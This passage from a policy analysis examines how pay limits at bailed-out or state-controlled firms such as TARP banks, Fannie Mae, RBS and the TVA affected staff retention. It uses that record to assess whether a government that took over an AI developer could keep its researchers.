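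The firms also complained that they could not predict the rules. Feinberg's office wrote down its method only after its first rulings, and some firms said they had learned of certain criteria only days or even hours beforehand. This kind of delay would hurt an AI developer more, because its staff would have other job offers while they waited.

### What the bank studies found

Firms' efforts to escape the pay limits suggest that the limits hurt them. Bank of America and Citigroup repaid their exceptional aid in December 2009, within ten weeks of Feinberg's first rulings, and both said the pay limits had influenced the decision. A former Bank of America executive told SIGTARP that the bank had done everything possible to get out. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules* describes an audit finding that regulators eased repayment terms for Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC, which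 had pushed for this partly to avoid the limits. By easing the terms, the regulators missed a chance to make the banks strengthen their finances further.

Pay at Bank of America rose quickly after the bank repaid the government. Feinberg had approved $19.3 million of long-term restricted stock for its top employees as a group. After the repayment, just four executives received $35.7 million in long-term awards. One executive got a 70% raise in two steps and left in a management reorganisation within eight months of the second.

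*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) compared banks that left the programme in 2009 with those that stayed. Banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. Larger banks, banks with stronger capital and fewer bad loans, and banks that raised private money in 2009 were also significantly more likely to do so. The link with pay fits what the bankers said, but it could partly reflect financial strength, since a healthy bank can afford both high pay and early repayment.

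Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch compared 228 listed banks that accepted TARP money with 35 that refused it after the Treasury had approved them, according to the University of Utah's *New Study Finds TARP Recipients Succeed, Despite Exec Pay Limits* (2012). Banks with higher chief executive pay were more likely to refuse. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) also found that concern over pay led banks to reject the money or leave the programme, and that strong banks tended to opt out.

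Cadman and his colleagues saw this as a benefit, because the limits kept away banks that did not need help. The banks that refused did as well as those that accepted. This argument for limits is harder to apply to an AI developer, because a state that wants control is not trying to keep strong companies away. If OpenAI were negotiating a voluntary transfer of shares, strict pay limits would give its executives a personal reason to refuse. In a compulsory takeover the company could not refuse, and staff who disliked the limits could avoid them only by resigning.

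Hayward (2012) also reports that banks that took TARP money had higher executive turnover than banks that refused it, though their performance did not suffer. Critics of the limits had predicted higher turnover. But banks chose whether to take the money, and those that accepted it were probably weaker on average, so their boards may have pushed some of the executives out.

Pramuan Bunkanwanicha, Alberta Di Giuli and Federica Salvadè followed 453 listed US banks, of which 211 received TARP money. ESCP Business School's *Bank risk after bailouts* reports that chief executives of the aided banks were significantly more likely than those of the other banks to keep their jobs during the crisis, from 2008 to 2010, but 15% less likely to keep them in the three years after it.

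If rivals had lured these people away with better pay, most of the departures should have come while the limits were in force. Many banks were free of the limits by 2011. The researchers think banks kept leaders with useful political connections while another bailout might still be necessary, then replaced them. An earlier version of the work, *The Effect of Bank Bailouts on CEO Careers* (Bunkanwanicha, Di Giuli and Salvadè, 2018), reports that the departing chief executives did not move to new executive posts, so poaching seems unlikely to explain most of the departures.

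The turnover results can both be true, because the chief executive of a rescued bank had a damaged reputation and few other job prospects, while a less prominent executive could leave more easily. An AI researcher is much more like the less prominent executive, and usually has far better offers.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Banks were cutting jobs in 2009, so an unhappy executive might not have had a better offer, whereas AI staff would usually have one. An AI developer under the same limits would probably keep a smaller share of its top people than the 91% General Motors kept during a recession in the car industry.

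People at the banks could also expect the limits to end. Citigroup told its employees that the limits would be short-term and that they should stay. A researcher at a state-controlled developer might face limits with no end date, as staff at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have.

The limits covered few people like her. The seven firms' best-paid employees were mostly executives, although Citigroup's vice chairman said the rules had also made it harder to hire and keep well-known traders. Traders are the closer comparison because they can take valuable skills to a rival, but the published figures do not separate them from managers. At an AI developer, the 20 best-paid employees below the senior executives would probably include many researchers, so a copy of the TARP rule would affect technical staff more than the original did. It would still leave out almost all employees, since 100 people are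 less than 2% of the staff at Anthropic.

All this suggests that the TARP record understates how many AI staff would leave under similar limits. The TARP limits were also far more generous than a federal pay scale, which is a more basic problem for supporters of civil service pay. Feinberg's method would barely reduce the pay of the researcher in the earlier example.

| Part of her yearly pay | At the company | Under Feinberg's method |
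|---|---|---|
| Cash salary | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Ordinary share grant | $1,000,000 | None |
| Long-term restricted stock, at most a third of the total | None | $467,000 |
| Stock salary | None | $533,000 |
| Total | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

Her salary is already below $500,000. Her total pay would not fall as long as $1.4 million is no more than the median for her job at rival developers, whereas the General Schedule would cut it by 82%. A law that exempted existing contracts, as the 2009 law did, could also protect her $4 million of unearned shares. Feinberg's record is therefore better evidence that a state can change the form of pay and trim the most extreme packages than that it can pay people a fifth of what they earned before.

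Using his method unchanged would be a mistake, though, because she would have less reason to stay. She would own her stock salary at once, and only the restricted stock would depend on further service. The restricted stock would also need a new end date, since a developer the state had taken over might have no aid to repay.

### Data that would settle the question

No published figures show how many AI staff leave when a developer cuts their pay. The most useful record would list everyone at a developer before and after a limit took effect, with their job, pay, unvested shares and, if they resigned, their new employer. It would also need to include the same information for rivals without a limit over the same months, a comparison missing from Feinberg's 85% figure. Comparing people just inside and just outside the limit would also help, but a cutoff at the 100th-best-paid employee would leave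 only a few dozen people to compare.

The record should also include rejected job offers, to catch cases like the General Motors candidates who never came to an interview. Researchers could test Benmosche's point about hearts and minds by comparing how long similar projects took before and after the limit, though projects at a frontier lab change so quickly that the comparison would be rough.

Developers could get a partial answer now, without a takeover. The fall in Anthropic's share price just after its listing cut the value of employees' unvested stock units while their jobs stayed the same. Everyone lost the same percentage, but some employees had far more unvested stock than others. If resignation rates later rose more among those with the most unvested stock than among those with little, that would be evidence that money keeps people there. The end of the lock-up would complicate the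 comparison, so the company would have to separate people with large vested holdings from recent hires.

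## Whether a pay settlement lasts: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, RBS and the TVA

The Special Master's pay limits ended when a firm repaid its exceptional aid. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship since September 2008. *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda* (Volkova, 2026) reports that a share offering that might end the conservatorship was still only a prospect in June 2026. In the first seven years, their chief executives' pay fell from as much as $6 million to $600,000, rose to $4 million, and fell back to $600,000. Staff offered a retention award by a state-controlled AI developer would have to guess whether its terms would last longer than these did.

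### Four pay levels in seven years

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the conservator, leaves daily business to the companies' boards but must approve the pay of senior executives.

| From | Chief executive's yearly pay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Up to $6 million | FHFA |
| 2012 | $600,000 | FHFA |
| July 2015 | $4 million | FHFA |
| November 2015 | $600,000 | Congress |

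FHFA approved the early packages to attract and keep managers at companies whose shares had become almost worthless. In autumn 2011, Politico reported that ten executives were getting nearly $13 million in bonuses. Five months later, Congress banned bonuses for the companies' senior executives during conservatorship as part of the STOCK Act, a law mainly about insider trading by members of Congress. Edward DeMarco, FHFA's acting director, capped chief executives' pay at $600,000 in 2012. A member of the House later attributed the cap to congressional and public concern, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2015). The companies' bailout totaled nearly $187.5 billion, according to the same debate.

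DeMarco's successor, Mel Watt, worried about keeping chief executives and planning for their replacement. In 2015, he let the boards propose paying them up to the 25th percentile of the market, or about $7.26 million, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New Legislation Seeks to Limit GSE Exec Salaries* (2015). The boards settled on $4 million, starting in July.

This was modest by market standards, but both parties opposed him. David Vitter, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, sponsored a bill to reverse it, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *President Signs Equity in Government Compensation Act of 2015* (2015). The Senate passed the bill without objection on the day it was introduced. The House passed it by voice vote, according to The MReport, and President Obama signed it on 25 November, ending the $4 million packages after less than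 five months.

The U.S. Congress' *Equity in Government Compensation Act of 2015* (2015) returns each chief executive's pay to its level on 1 January 2015 and forbids any later increase while the company is in conservatorship or receivership. The Act does not state that level, which was $600,000. Because there is no adjustment for inflation, the $600,000 has lost more than a quarter of its value.

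### Fannie Mae's highly paid president

The 2015 law covered only the chief executives. The FHFA Office of Inspector General (2019) reported that 34 people at Fannie Mae earned more than its chief executive in 2017, and nine earned more than $1 million.

Early in 2018, Fannie Mae's chief executive, Timothy Mayopoulos, told FHFA that he would probably leave by the end of the year. In June, the board blamed this largely on the pay cap and the slim chance that the conservatorship would end soon. It doubted that any senior executive would accept the job, because the best-paid of them would take a pay cut of more than 70%. The board offered no data to support this.

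Mayopoulos had been both president and chief executive. The board proposed splitting the jobs and making the chief financial officer, David Benson, president on at least his existing pay of $3.25 million. The president would run operations and report to the chief executive. Watt agreed in July. Less than seven weeks after Benson started, the board approved a raise to $3.6 million, which FHFA also approved. Fannie Mae was then paying $4.2 million a year for the duties Mayopoulos had performed for $600,000.

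The inspector general found that FHFA's approval in effect circumvented the cap. FHFA replied that Congress had limited the pay of only one post. The wording of the law seems to support FHFA. But the inspector general pointed out that, by that reasoning, Fannie Mae could have kept creating well-paid posts and giving each of them part of the chief executive's job.

Watt also told the board to send him the plan directly instead of through FHFA's usual system, so only he and one adviser at the agency knew about it. The adviser said they feared a leak, and that news of Mayopoulos's likely departure could disrupt the company's management. Secrecy may have prevented disruption for a few months, but it left FHFA's staff unable to check whether Fannie Mae had met the conditions of the approval.

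Freddie Mac did much the same. David Brickman became its president in September 2018 on $3.25 million, but the cap would apply to his pay once he became chief executive the following July, according to American Banker's *FHFA allowed GSEs to circumvent salary cap*. He took the job anyway, with an 82% pay cut, the same percentage that the example researcher would lose on the General Schedule. He left after about 18 months and went on to run a private property lender.

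Freddie Mac had interim chief executives for about 20 of the 60 months from January 2021 to December 2025. FHFA's director dismissed one permanent chief executive in March 2025, so pay was not the only cause. In a 2019 securities filing, Fannie Mae appeared to blame its pay restrictions for Mayopoulos's departure, and it warned that several senior departures at once could harm the business (Muolo, 2019, *In SEC Filing, Fannie Mae Gets Vocal on FHFA-Mandated Pay Restrictions*).

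The harm does not seem to have been severe. Both companies have made money every year since 2012, and the cap did not affect most of the people below the chief executive. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI developer, provided that Congress limits only the chief executive's pay. It is less reassuring if Congress also limits pay for other highly paid staff, since a researcher on $1.4 million would have been among Fannie Mae's ten best-paid employees in 2017. Guaranteeing mortgages is also a more settled business than training frontier models, so a mortgage guarantor can probably run for longer without a permanent leader.

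Officials sometimes pushed pay up as well. Shortly before he left office in June 2021, Watt's successor, Mark Calabria, pressed Fannie Mae's chief executive to give one executive a $250,000 bonus (Hollier 2022, *OIG*). The inspector general said this may have broken the bonus ban. Staff who see an official seek a bonus for one favoured colleague might reasonably conclude that their own pay depends on who runs the agency.

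Their jobs may depend on it too. In August 2026, Fannie Mae lost a dozen officials in one round of dismissals, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). An official attributed some of the cuts to AI taking over the work. A retention award that requires an employee to stay until a set date is worth little if a new director can dismiss her the week before, so the contract would need to pay out on dismissal without cause, as AIG's did.

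### The Royal Bank of Scotland's bonus

Britain tried to keep ministers out of such decisions. In November 2008, the Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage the state's bank shares commercially and at arm's length. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) would set its own pay, and UKFI would vote on it as a large investor would.

On 26 January 2012, RBS awarded its chief executive, Stephen Hester, shares worth £963,000 on top of his £1.2 million salary. The state owned 82% of the bank. RBS had recruited Hester after the rescue, so he had not caused its collapse, and the award was less than half his bonus for the previous year. Ministers disliked it but did not block it, reportedly because they feared the board would resign. The Labour opposition then said it would force a vote in the House of Commons. Hester gave up the shares on 29 January, before any vote.

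UKFI's independence could stop a minister from quietly changing Hester's award, but members of parliament could still ask why a bank that taxpayers had rescued was paying it. His contract did not help either, because nobody broke it. He gave up the money because keeping it had become too unpleasant, which no contract can prevent. He later said that he had considered resigning, but he stayed until 2013. His successor, Ross McEwan, agreed at the outset to take no bonus for his first two years.

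UKFI restricted pay more directly in 2014. European rules limited bankers' bonuses to one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval. RBS wanted the higher limit, which its main rivals were adopting, but dropped the idea when UKFI said it would vote against it. The lower limit affected many more people than Hester's bonus did. The state sold its last shares in the bank in May 2025, so anyone waiting for normal pay rules to return would have waited almost 17 years.

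### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Pay at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) looks better protected, because Congress required the board by law to base it on a yearly survey of similar jobs at private companies, public utilities and governments. The president appoints the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, as CKOM notes.

President Trump first attacked the pay of the TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, in April 2020. In a memo to staff, the board's chair, Skip Thompson, defended Lyash's $8.1 million package and complained of "ill-informed opinions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal utility board backs CEO after Trump takes aim at salary*. In August, Trump dismissed Thompson and another director, mainly over the hiring of foreign workers. He also said the next chief executive must earn no more than $500,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

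TVA reversed the hiring decision but did not cut Lyash's pay. He stayed for nearly five more years, and Fortune (2025) put his total pay for the 2024 budget year at more than $10.5 million, including pension and performance awards. TVA answered critics by noting that its chief executive's pay was in the bottom quarter for the power industry. The law helped protect his job and pay, but so did Trump's loss in the presidential election three months after he made his demand.

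Trump returned to the subject in his second term. In spring 2025, the board chose Don Moul, the chief operating officer, to succeed Lyash, against the wishes of Tennessee's senators. The next day, Trump dismissed the chair, leaving the board with too few directors to make formal decisions, according to E&E News' *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*. The White House then asked the three remaining directors to seek Moul's resignation. They refused in a letter that Kaufman reprinted in *The letter the TVA sent Trump rejecting his demand*.

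By March 2026, Trump's appointees made up a majority of the board. In the White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), he told the directors to give more weight to government salaries in their survey. He also recommended that they limit every employee's total pay to $500,000 in new pay arrangements, "if consistent with" that survey. These qualifications suggest that the White House's lawyers took the survey law seriously. But the law lets the board choose the survey's weights, and changing them can change the result.

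The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the limit by comparison with the president's own $400,000 salary. It also described TVA's money as both "taxpayer dollars" and "ratepayer funds", although nearly all of it comes from selling electricity. This suggests that a profitable AI developer may struggle to defend high pay by saying that its customers cover the cost.

The limit would have cut the pay of more than 200 people, and Moul's by over 90%. Camacho (2026) reports in *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* that Moul announced his departure weeks after the memorandum. The timing only suggests a link to the limit, because Moul described his departure as retirement and the White House had wanted him out for a year. Camacho quotes Craig Shirley, a conservative consultant, who objected that TVA competes for staff with the largest private utilities, not with other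 government agencies.

Energy Central reported that by the end of May the board had cut 15 executive posts, halted a retirement plan and frozen executive pay for the rest of the financial year, but still intended to use market medians as its guide. This first response did not include a fixed cap. Some of the tightening began before the memorandum. The executive retirement plan in TVA's 2025 annual report counts service and pay only up to September 2025, so participants keep the credit they had already earned but earn no more after that date.

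Mike Skaggs came out of retirement to replace Moul. His package, a $500,000 salary plus up to $499,000 for performance, is the lowest since Congress created the post in 2006, according to *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* (Dassow, 2026). With the full performance award, he would earn about 90% less than Lyash did in 2024, but almost double the president's limit.

TVA made Skaggs its permanent chief executive on 12 November 2026. *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (Everett, 2026) reports that TVA also split his job, making the chief financial officer, Tom Rice, president as well, in charge of daily operations. The split closely resembles Fannie Mae's, but TVA gave no sign that pay was the reason. The US president's pay limit covers all TVA employees, so moving duties to a better-paid colleague would not avoid it.

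Skaggs's appointment shows that a public body can hire an experienced leader for a small fraction of what it paid before. He said he returned because he cared about TVA and its employees. But he had already retired, and a developer cannot staff its research teams with retirees.

### How much staff would discount a promise

Suppose a state-controlled developer offers the example researcher $4 million to replace her unvested shares, provided she stays two years. She thinks there is a 20% chance each year that officials or Congress will cancel the award. The chance that it survives both years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so on average she can expect $2.56 million. A rival could match that by offering about $2.6 million that she trusted she would receive.

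The 20% is an assumption, but it is roughly in line with the record at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The authorities cut their chief executives' pay twice in 18 years, which implies about an 11% chance of a cut in any given year. Both cuts came in the first seven years, before the law froze the pay, and the chance over that period alone was nearly 30% a year. Ordinary researchers might face a lower risk because the cuts at those companies fell mainly on the chief executives, but the TVA memorandum covered everyone.

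To make up for her doubts, the developer would have to promise $6.25 million. For 300 people, the extra promises would come to $675 million. The larger figure would also make a better news story, which increases the chance of cancellation and so the amount the developer has to promise. At some point, a bigger award may be worth less to the person receiving it than a smaller one.

Paying sooner helps more. If the developer paid the $4 million in eight quarterly instalments and the yearly risk stayed at 20%, she could expect about $3.1 million. But each payment, like each vesting of shares, reduces what she would lose by leaving.

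### Legal forms that make a promise more credible

A conservator's approval is weak protection because the next head of the agency can withdraw it. The conservator may also be able to block payments that the company promised before the takeover. Freddie Mac dismissed its chief financial officer, Anthony Piszel, within weeks of entering conservatorship. His contract promised severance pay, but FHFA told the company not to pay it. Piszel sued the government for taking his property and lost in a federal appeals court in 2016. The court reasoned that he could still sue Freddie Mac for breach of contract, though such a suit would be slow.

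Writing the pay rule into a statute is better. TVA's survey law prevented a determined president from getting most of what he wanted for years, until TVA had a new board. A law for an AI developer could go further by naming the comparison companies and the target percentile, which would leave a board less room to reweight the survey. It could also give directors fixed terms and protect them from dismissal without cause, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections. Congress could still change the law, and the Senate passed its 2015 pay bill in a day.

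Staff who have a signed contract with the United States itself have a claim they can enforce after the law changes. In *United States v. Larionoff* (1977), Navy sailors had agreed to extend their service in return for a bonus, and Congress abolished the bonus before some of the extensions began. The Supreme Court held that the Navy still owed them the bonus. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Court made the government liable for damages after a 1989 law broke regulators' promises to savings banks that had taken over failing rivals. The banks waited seven years for that ruling and longer for any money. An AI developer's staff would therefore want the government to sign their awards alongside the company and explicitly accept the risk that Congress might change the rules.

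Congress has also tended to spare existing agreements when it limits pay, as it did with the 2009 bonus ban and the 2013 reimbursement cap. But this protection is not reliable, since the 2015 law suspended pay packages that FHFA had already approved for that year. An award signed before the takeover would probably be safer than one that officials approved afterwards.

Money already in an independent trust is even safer, because it can be paid out without another decision by an agency or Congress. Opponents could still try to tax the payments, as the House did with AIG's, or shame people into giving them up, as happened to Hester.

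Tradable shares have a different advantage. Employees hold the same property as pension funds and other outside investors, so a government that tried to cancel the shares would face all of those owners in court. The government's decisions as owner could still lower the share price, and staff would have no claim for that loss. The researcher might therefore prefer a mixture of shares that she already owns, cash from a trust every quarter, and a contract that pays her in full if a new director dismisses her.

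## How far money decides whether AI researchers stay

Meta made the largest known pay offers in AI in 2025. By one estimate, it then lost about 19% of its research scientists in a year, the highest rate among four frontier developers. High pay attracts researchers but seems to do much less to keep them, and a government that matched Meta's pay might have the same trouble keeping its researchers.

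### Turnover at four developers

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring, produced the earliest useful comparison. It measured the share of recruits still at a company after two years, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry level tech jobs* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had the highest share, at 80%, and Meta the lowest, at 64%. At a steady rate of departure, Anthropic would lose about 11% of its staff a year and Meta 20%.

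*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, and it may have missed some researchers with little public profile.

| Developer | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each departure (Zeki, 2026) |
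|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |

A fast-growing company scores well on Zeki's ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. A company that starts the year with 100 people, grows that fast and makes 22 hires for each departure will hire about 159 people and lose about 7, or 4% of its average headcount. The same calculation for OpenAI, which has a growth rate of 97%, gives about 21 departures, or 14%. The figures are rough because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods, but OpenAI seems to lose people considerably faster.

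DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If staff left a state-controlled developer in the same pattern, most of them would go to its main competitors.

The 19% estimate for Meta comes with a claim that the company hired 778 research scientists in 12 months and lost 785. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, relayed these numbers in November and credited them to an August count by People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn data. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and People in AI used keywords to decide who counted as a research scientist. 宁明亮Seerning warns that such data support only rough comparisons between companies. The net loss of seven is less than 1% of either total, so it cannot show whether Meta's research staff shrank.

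Zeki's figure of three hires for each departure at Meta looks very different, but it covers 2025 and a wider range of jobs. Meta also cut 600 AI jobs, according to R&D World, and about 8,000 jobs across the company in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Some of the 785 were therefore probably dismissed rather than choosing to leave despite Meta's pay. Still, a 19% rate of loss is about what SignalFire's figures implied for Meta before the 2025 offers, so the offers made no obvious difference to turnover.

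### Researchers who received very large offers

Andrew Tulloch, who turned down a reported $1.5 billion offer from Meta and joined the company a few months later, left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. He seems to have stayed those last months to finish the work, unless the launch also triggered a payment.

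Google had a similar experience with Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In 2024 it paid more than $2 billion to bring him back, along with part of the team at his startup, Character.ai. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

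According to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), Metz left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and had joined Meta by August. OpenAI could have raised his pay, so people who move this often are probably responding to other things as well.

Refused job offers get less publicity than accepted ones. In July 2025, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines and that none had accepted. But four of the company's co-founders left within about a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said the role was harming her health, and then reportedly rejoined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) points out that young labs cannot afford to match larger companies' cash pay for many people, and that staff may see the young labs' stock options as riskier. A researcher who refuses one offer may accept another once her employer's prospects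 get worse.

These cases involve a few famous people, and reporters notice researchers who change jobs more than those who stay. But the cases show that even enormous sums may keep a researcher for only a year or two. That might be long enough for a state that needs someone to finish one model, but not for a state that wants a permanent laboratory.

Anthropic's record is the best evidence that something besides pay keeps people. In 2025, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture, including researchers' autonomy and the lack of office politics over titles. Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, which would have kept many people anyway, but OpenAI's shares rose steeply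 over the same period and it kept fewer of its recruits.

That record may not describe Anthropic's current staff. People in AI found that nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the previous 12 months. According to a source cited in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has worried privately that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, a pay cut would now drive out a larger share of Anthropic's staff than it would have two years ago.

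### What sellable shares change

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let many of its staff start selling their shares. Supporters of lower public pay can argue that rich staff do not need high salaries. Opponents can answer that rich staff do not need to work, so they are free to quit if the pay is too low.

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example sells her vested shares and has about $3.76 million left after tax. A 4% return would give her about $150,000 a year. With the top General Schedule salary of $197,200, she would have about $347,000, not far below her present salary of $400,000. She could take a civil service job without changing how she lives. She could also live comfortably on her savings for a year while she decided what to do next.

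A wealthy researcher could still earn over $1 million a year more at a rival than in the civil service, but her savings make it easier to ignore the difference. For wealthy staff, the decision to stay should therefore depend more on the work itself. Many of them might stay at modest pay after a takeover they supported, but they could leave at once if they opposed it. Recent hires have much less freedom, because most of their shares have not vested.

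However, wealthy staff do not always feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their lucrative careers ended. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining power. For a researcher who believes she has three years of high earnings left, two years in government would be very expensive, because her high-paying job might be gone when she returned.

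There is little evidence yet on whether Anthropic's staff will stay. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but nobody appears to have published figures for the weeks since. Most staff shares are still under the lock-up, which may be delaying some departures.

When Anthropic let staff sell shares in April 2026, many reportedly held back, probably because they expected the price to rise, as it did. This suggests that few of them urgently wanted money so they could leave, but it doesn't show whether they would stay after a takeover, when they might expect the price to fall.

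### Reasons other than pay

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left recently because of rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. They also cited low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. According to Axios, staff at other companies also cite access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

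Computing power should help the state keep researchers, at least at first. A government that took over a whole developer would also control its data centres, so it could promise researchers more computing time than a startup could, though a new agency without its own machines could not. The promise would be less attractive if officials kept diverting the machines to urgent military or intelligence work.

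Colleagues matter because researchers often leave in groups. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three well-known colleagues to found a startup. Under a retention plan for 300 key people, failing to keep one person might therefore mean losing a whole team, so it may make sense to offer some awards to teams.

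The evidence that researchers leave over limits on publishing is weaker than it first looks. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and begun delaying some sensitive ones by six months. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that DeepMind's hiring record got worse over the same period. But 39% of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep much of their research secret, so most of that group were probably not looking for freedom to publish.

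Many researchers have already given up some freedom to publish for higher pay. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved from universities to companies published less and patented more. The top 1% of company scientists who still published earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. A state-controlled developer could probably restrict publishing without losing most of its staff if it kept pay high. Cutting pay and classifying the research at the same time would be riskier, because researchers would lose both the money and the public credit.

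A change in the work may matter more than pay. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Staff would experience something similar in a government takeover, because they would keep the same employer but work toward a new purpose.

*Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*, by Gergely, reports that Meta moved 20–30% of its software engineers to labelling data with almost no notice. It links the resignations that followed to this move and to the layoffs. Most of those engineers were not frontier researchers, but frontier researchers would have even more employers to choose from if a government reassigned them the same way.

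The AlphaFold team is less convincing evidence of this effect. DeepMind moved most of the original paper's authors to other projects, and 13 of the 29 have left the company since the paper appeared in 2021. That is about 11% a year, almost the same rate that SignalFire's figures imply for DeepMind as a whole.

**Nationality** could force out people who want to stay. Only US citizens can normally get a security clearance, although agencies can give foreign specialists limited access to particular secrets. The government also reserves most civil service jobs for citizens. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, another version of Dinlersoz and Goldschlag's study, found that the US-born share of AI researchers in industry had fallen by 5.5 percentage points. Researchers from China and India accounted for almost all the change. Many people born abroad have become citizens and could apply for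 clearance, but having close relatives in China might delay or block an application.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that the United States and China are both extending their lead in attracting leading AI researchers, so a researcher who could not get clearance would have good alternatives. A state that classified all of the developer's work could lose some of its best people to the country it most wanted to stay ahead of. Classifying only the most sensitive projects would avoid much of this loss, but it would keep non-citizens from working on some of the most important research.

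### Staff campaigns in 2026

AI staff spent much of 2026 arguing with their employers about how to use and regulate AI. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter asking the US government to back an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes other campaigns. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI staff say they helped persuade the company to accept more regulation. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

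The letters suggest that many staff would judge a takeover by its purpose. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to do more, whereas the letter during the Pentagon dispute opposed some government uses of AI. Someone could easily support both, and might stay at a developer the state took over to slow a dangerous race but leave one it took over to build weapons, even if the pay was the same.

Higher pay would be a poor way to keep researchers who object to the work. If a rival offers a researcher work she approves of, the state has to pay her more than the rival would to make up for her objection, and some researchers would not stay for any amount.

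Far more people have protested than resigned so far. The best-known resignation is Jacob Coxon's. He was a researcher at Anthropic and publicly attacked the company's safety practices as he left. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns but stayed. They may have stayed for their unvested shares, because they believed they could change the company from inside, or both. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people are slower to leave an organisation when they think complaining will work, and complaining apparently did work at OpenAI.

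Staff might have less influence at a state-controlled developer than at a private one. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and officials may worry less than a company's managers about losing researchers to a competitor. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A government that took over a developer partly to end such resistance should expect more of its critics to resign, because they would have fewer ways to be heard.

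A government could keep more AI researchers by stating in law what the developer may be used for and giving staff a protected way to object. Both would cost little compared with a retention plan. But researchers would have to believe that the rules would last, and they have the same reasons to doubt that as to doubt a promise about pay.

### Whether staff will soon matter less

Whether researchers stay would matter much less if AI could do their jobs. In June 2026, the AI commentator Andrew Curran disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, arguing that automated research would let a government run a lab without its staff. Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this would remove the people who could object.

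Anthropic's figures give Curran's claim some support. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, Claude would lead all of the work by early 2028. Even a two-year retention award signed now would still be running then.

A straight-line projection is only a guess, though, because progress could speed up as AI helps improve its successors, or slow down when only the hardest tasks remain. Anthropic also relied on ratings from its own models. Claude did this work under human supervision, so a government would still need people who could tell when Claude was wrong.

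Google DeepMind's figures suggest greater dependence on staff. AI wrote most of its production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If everyone left, most of the work would stop until the company found replacements. DeepMind may need less than 88% of its engineers, though, since one person can now steer many more changes than before.

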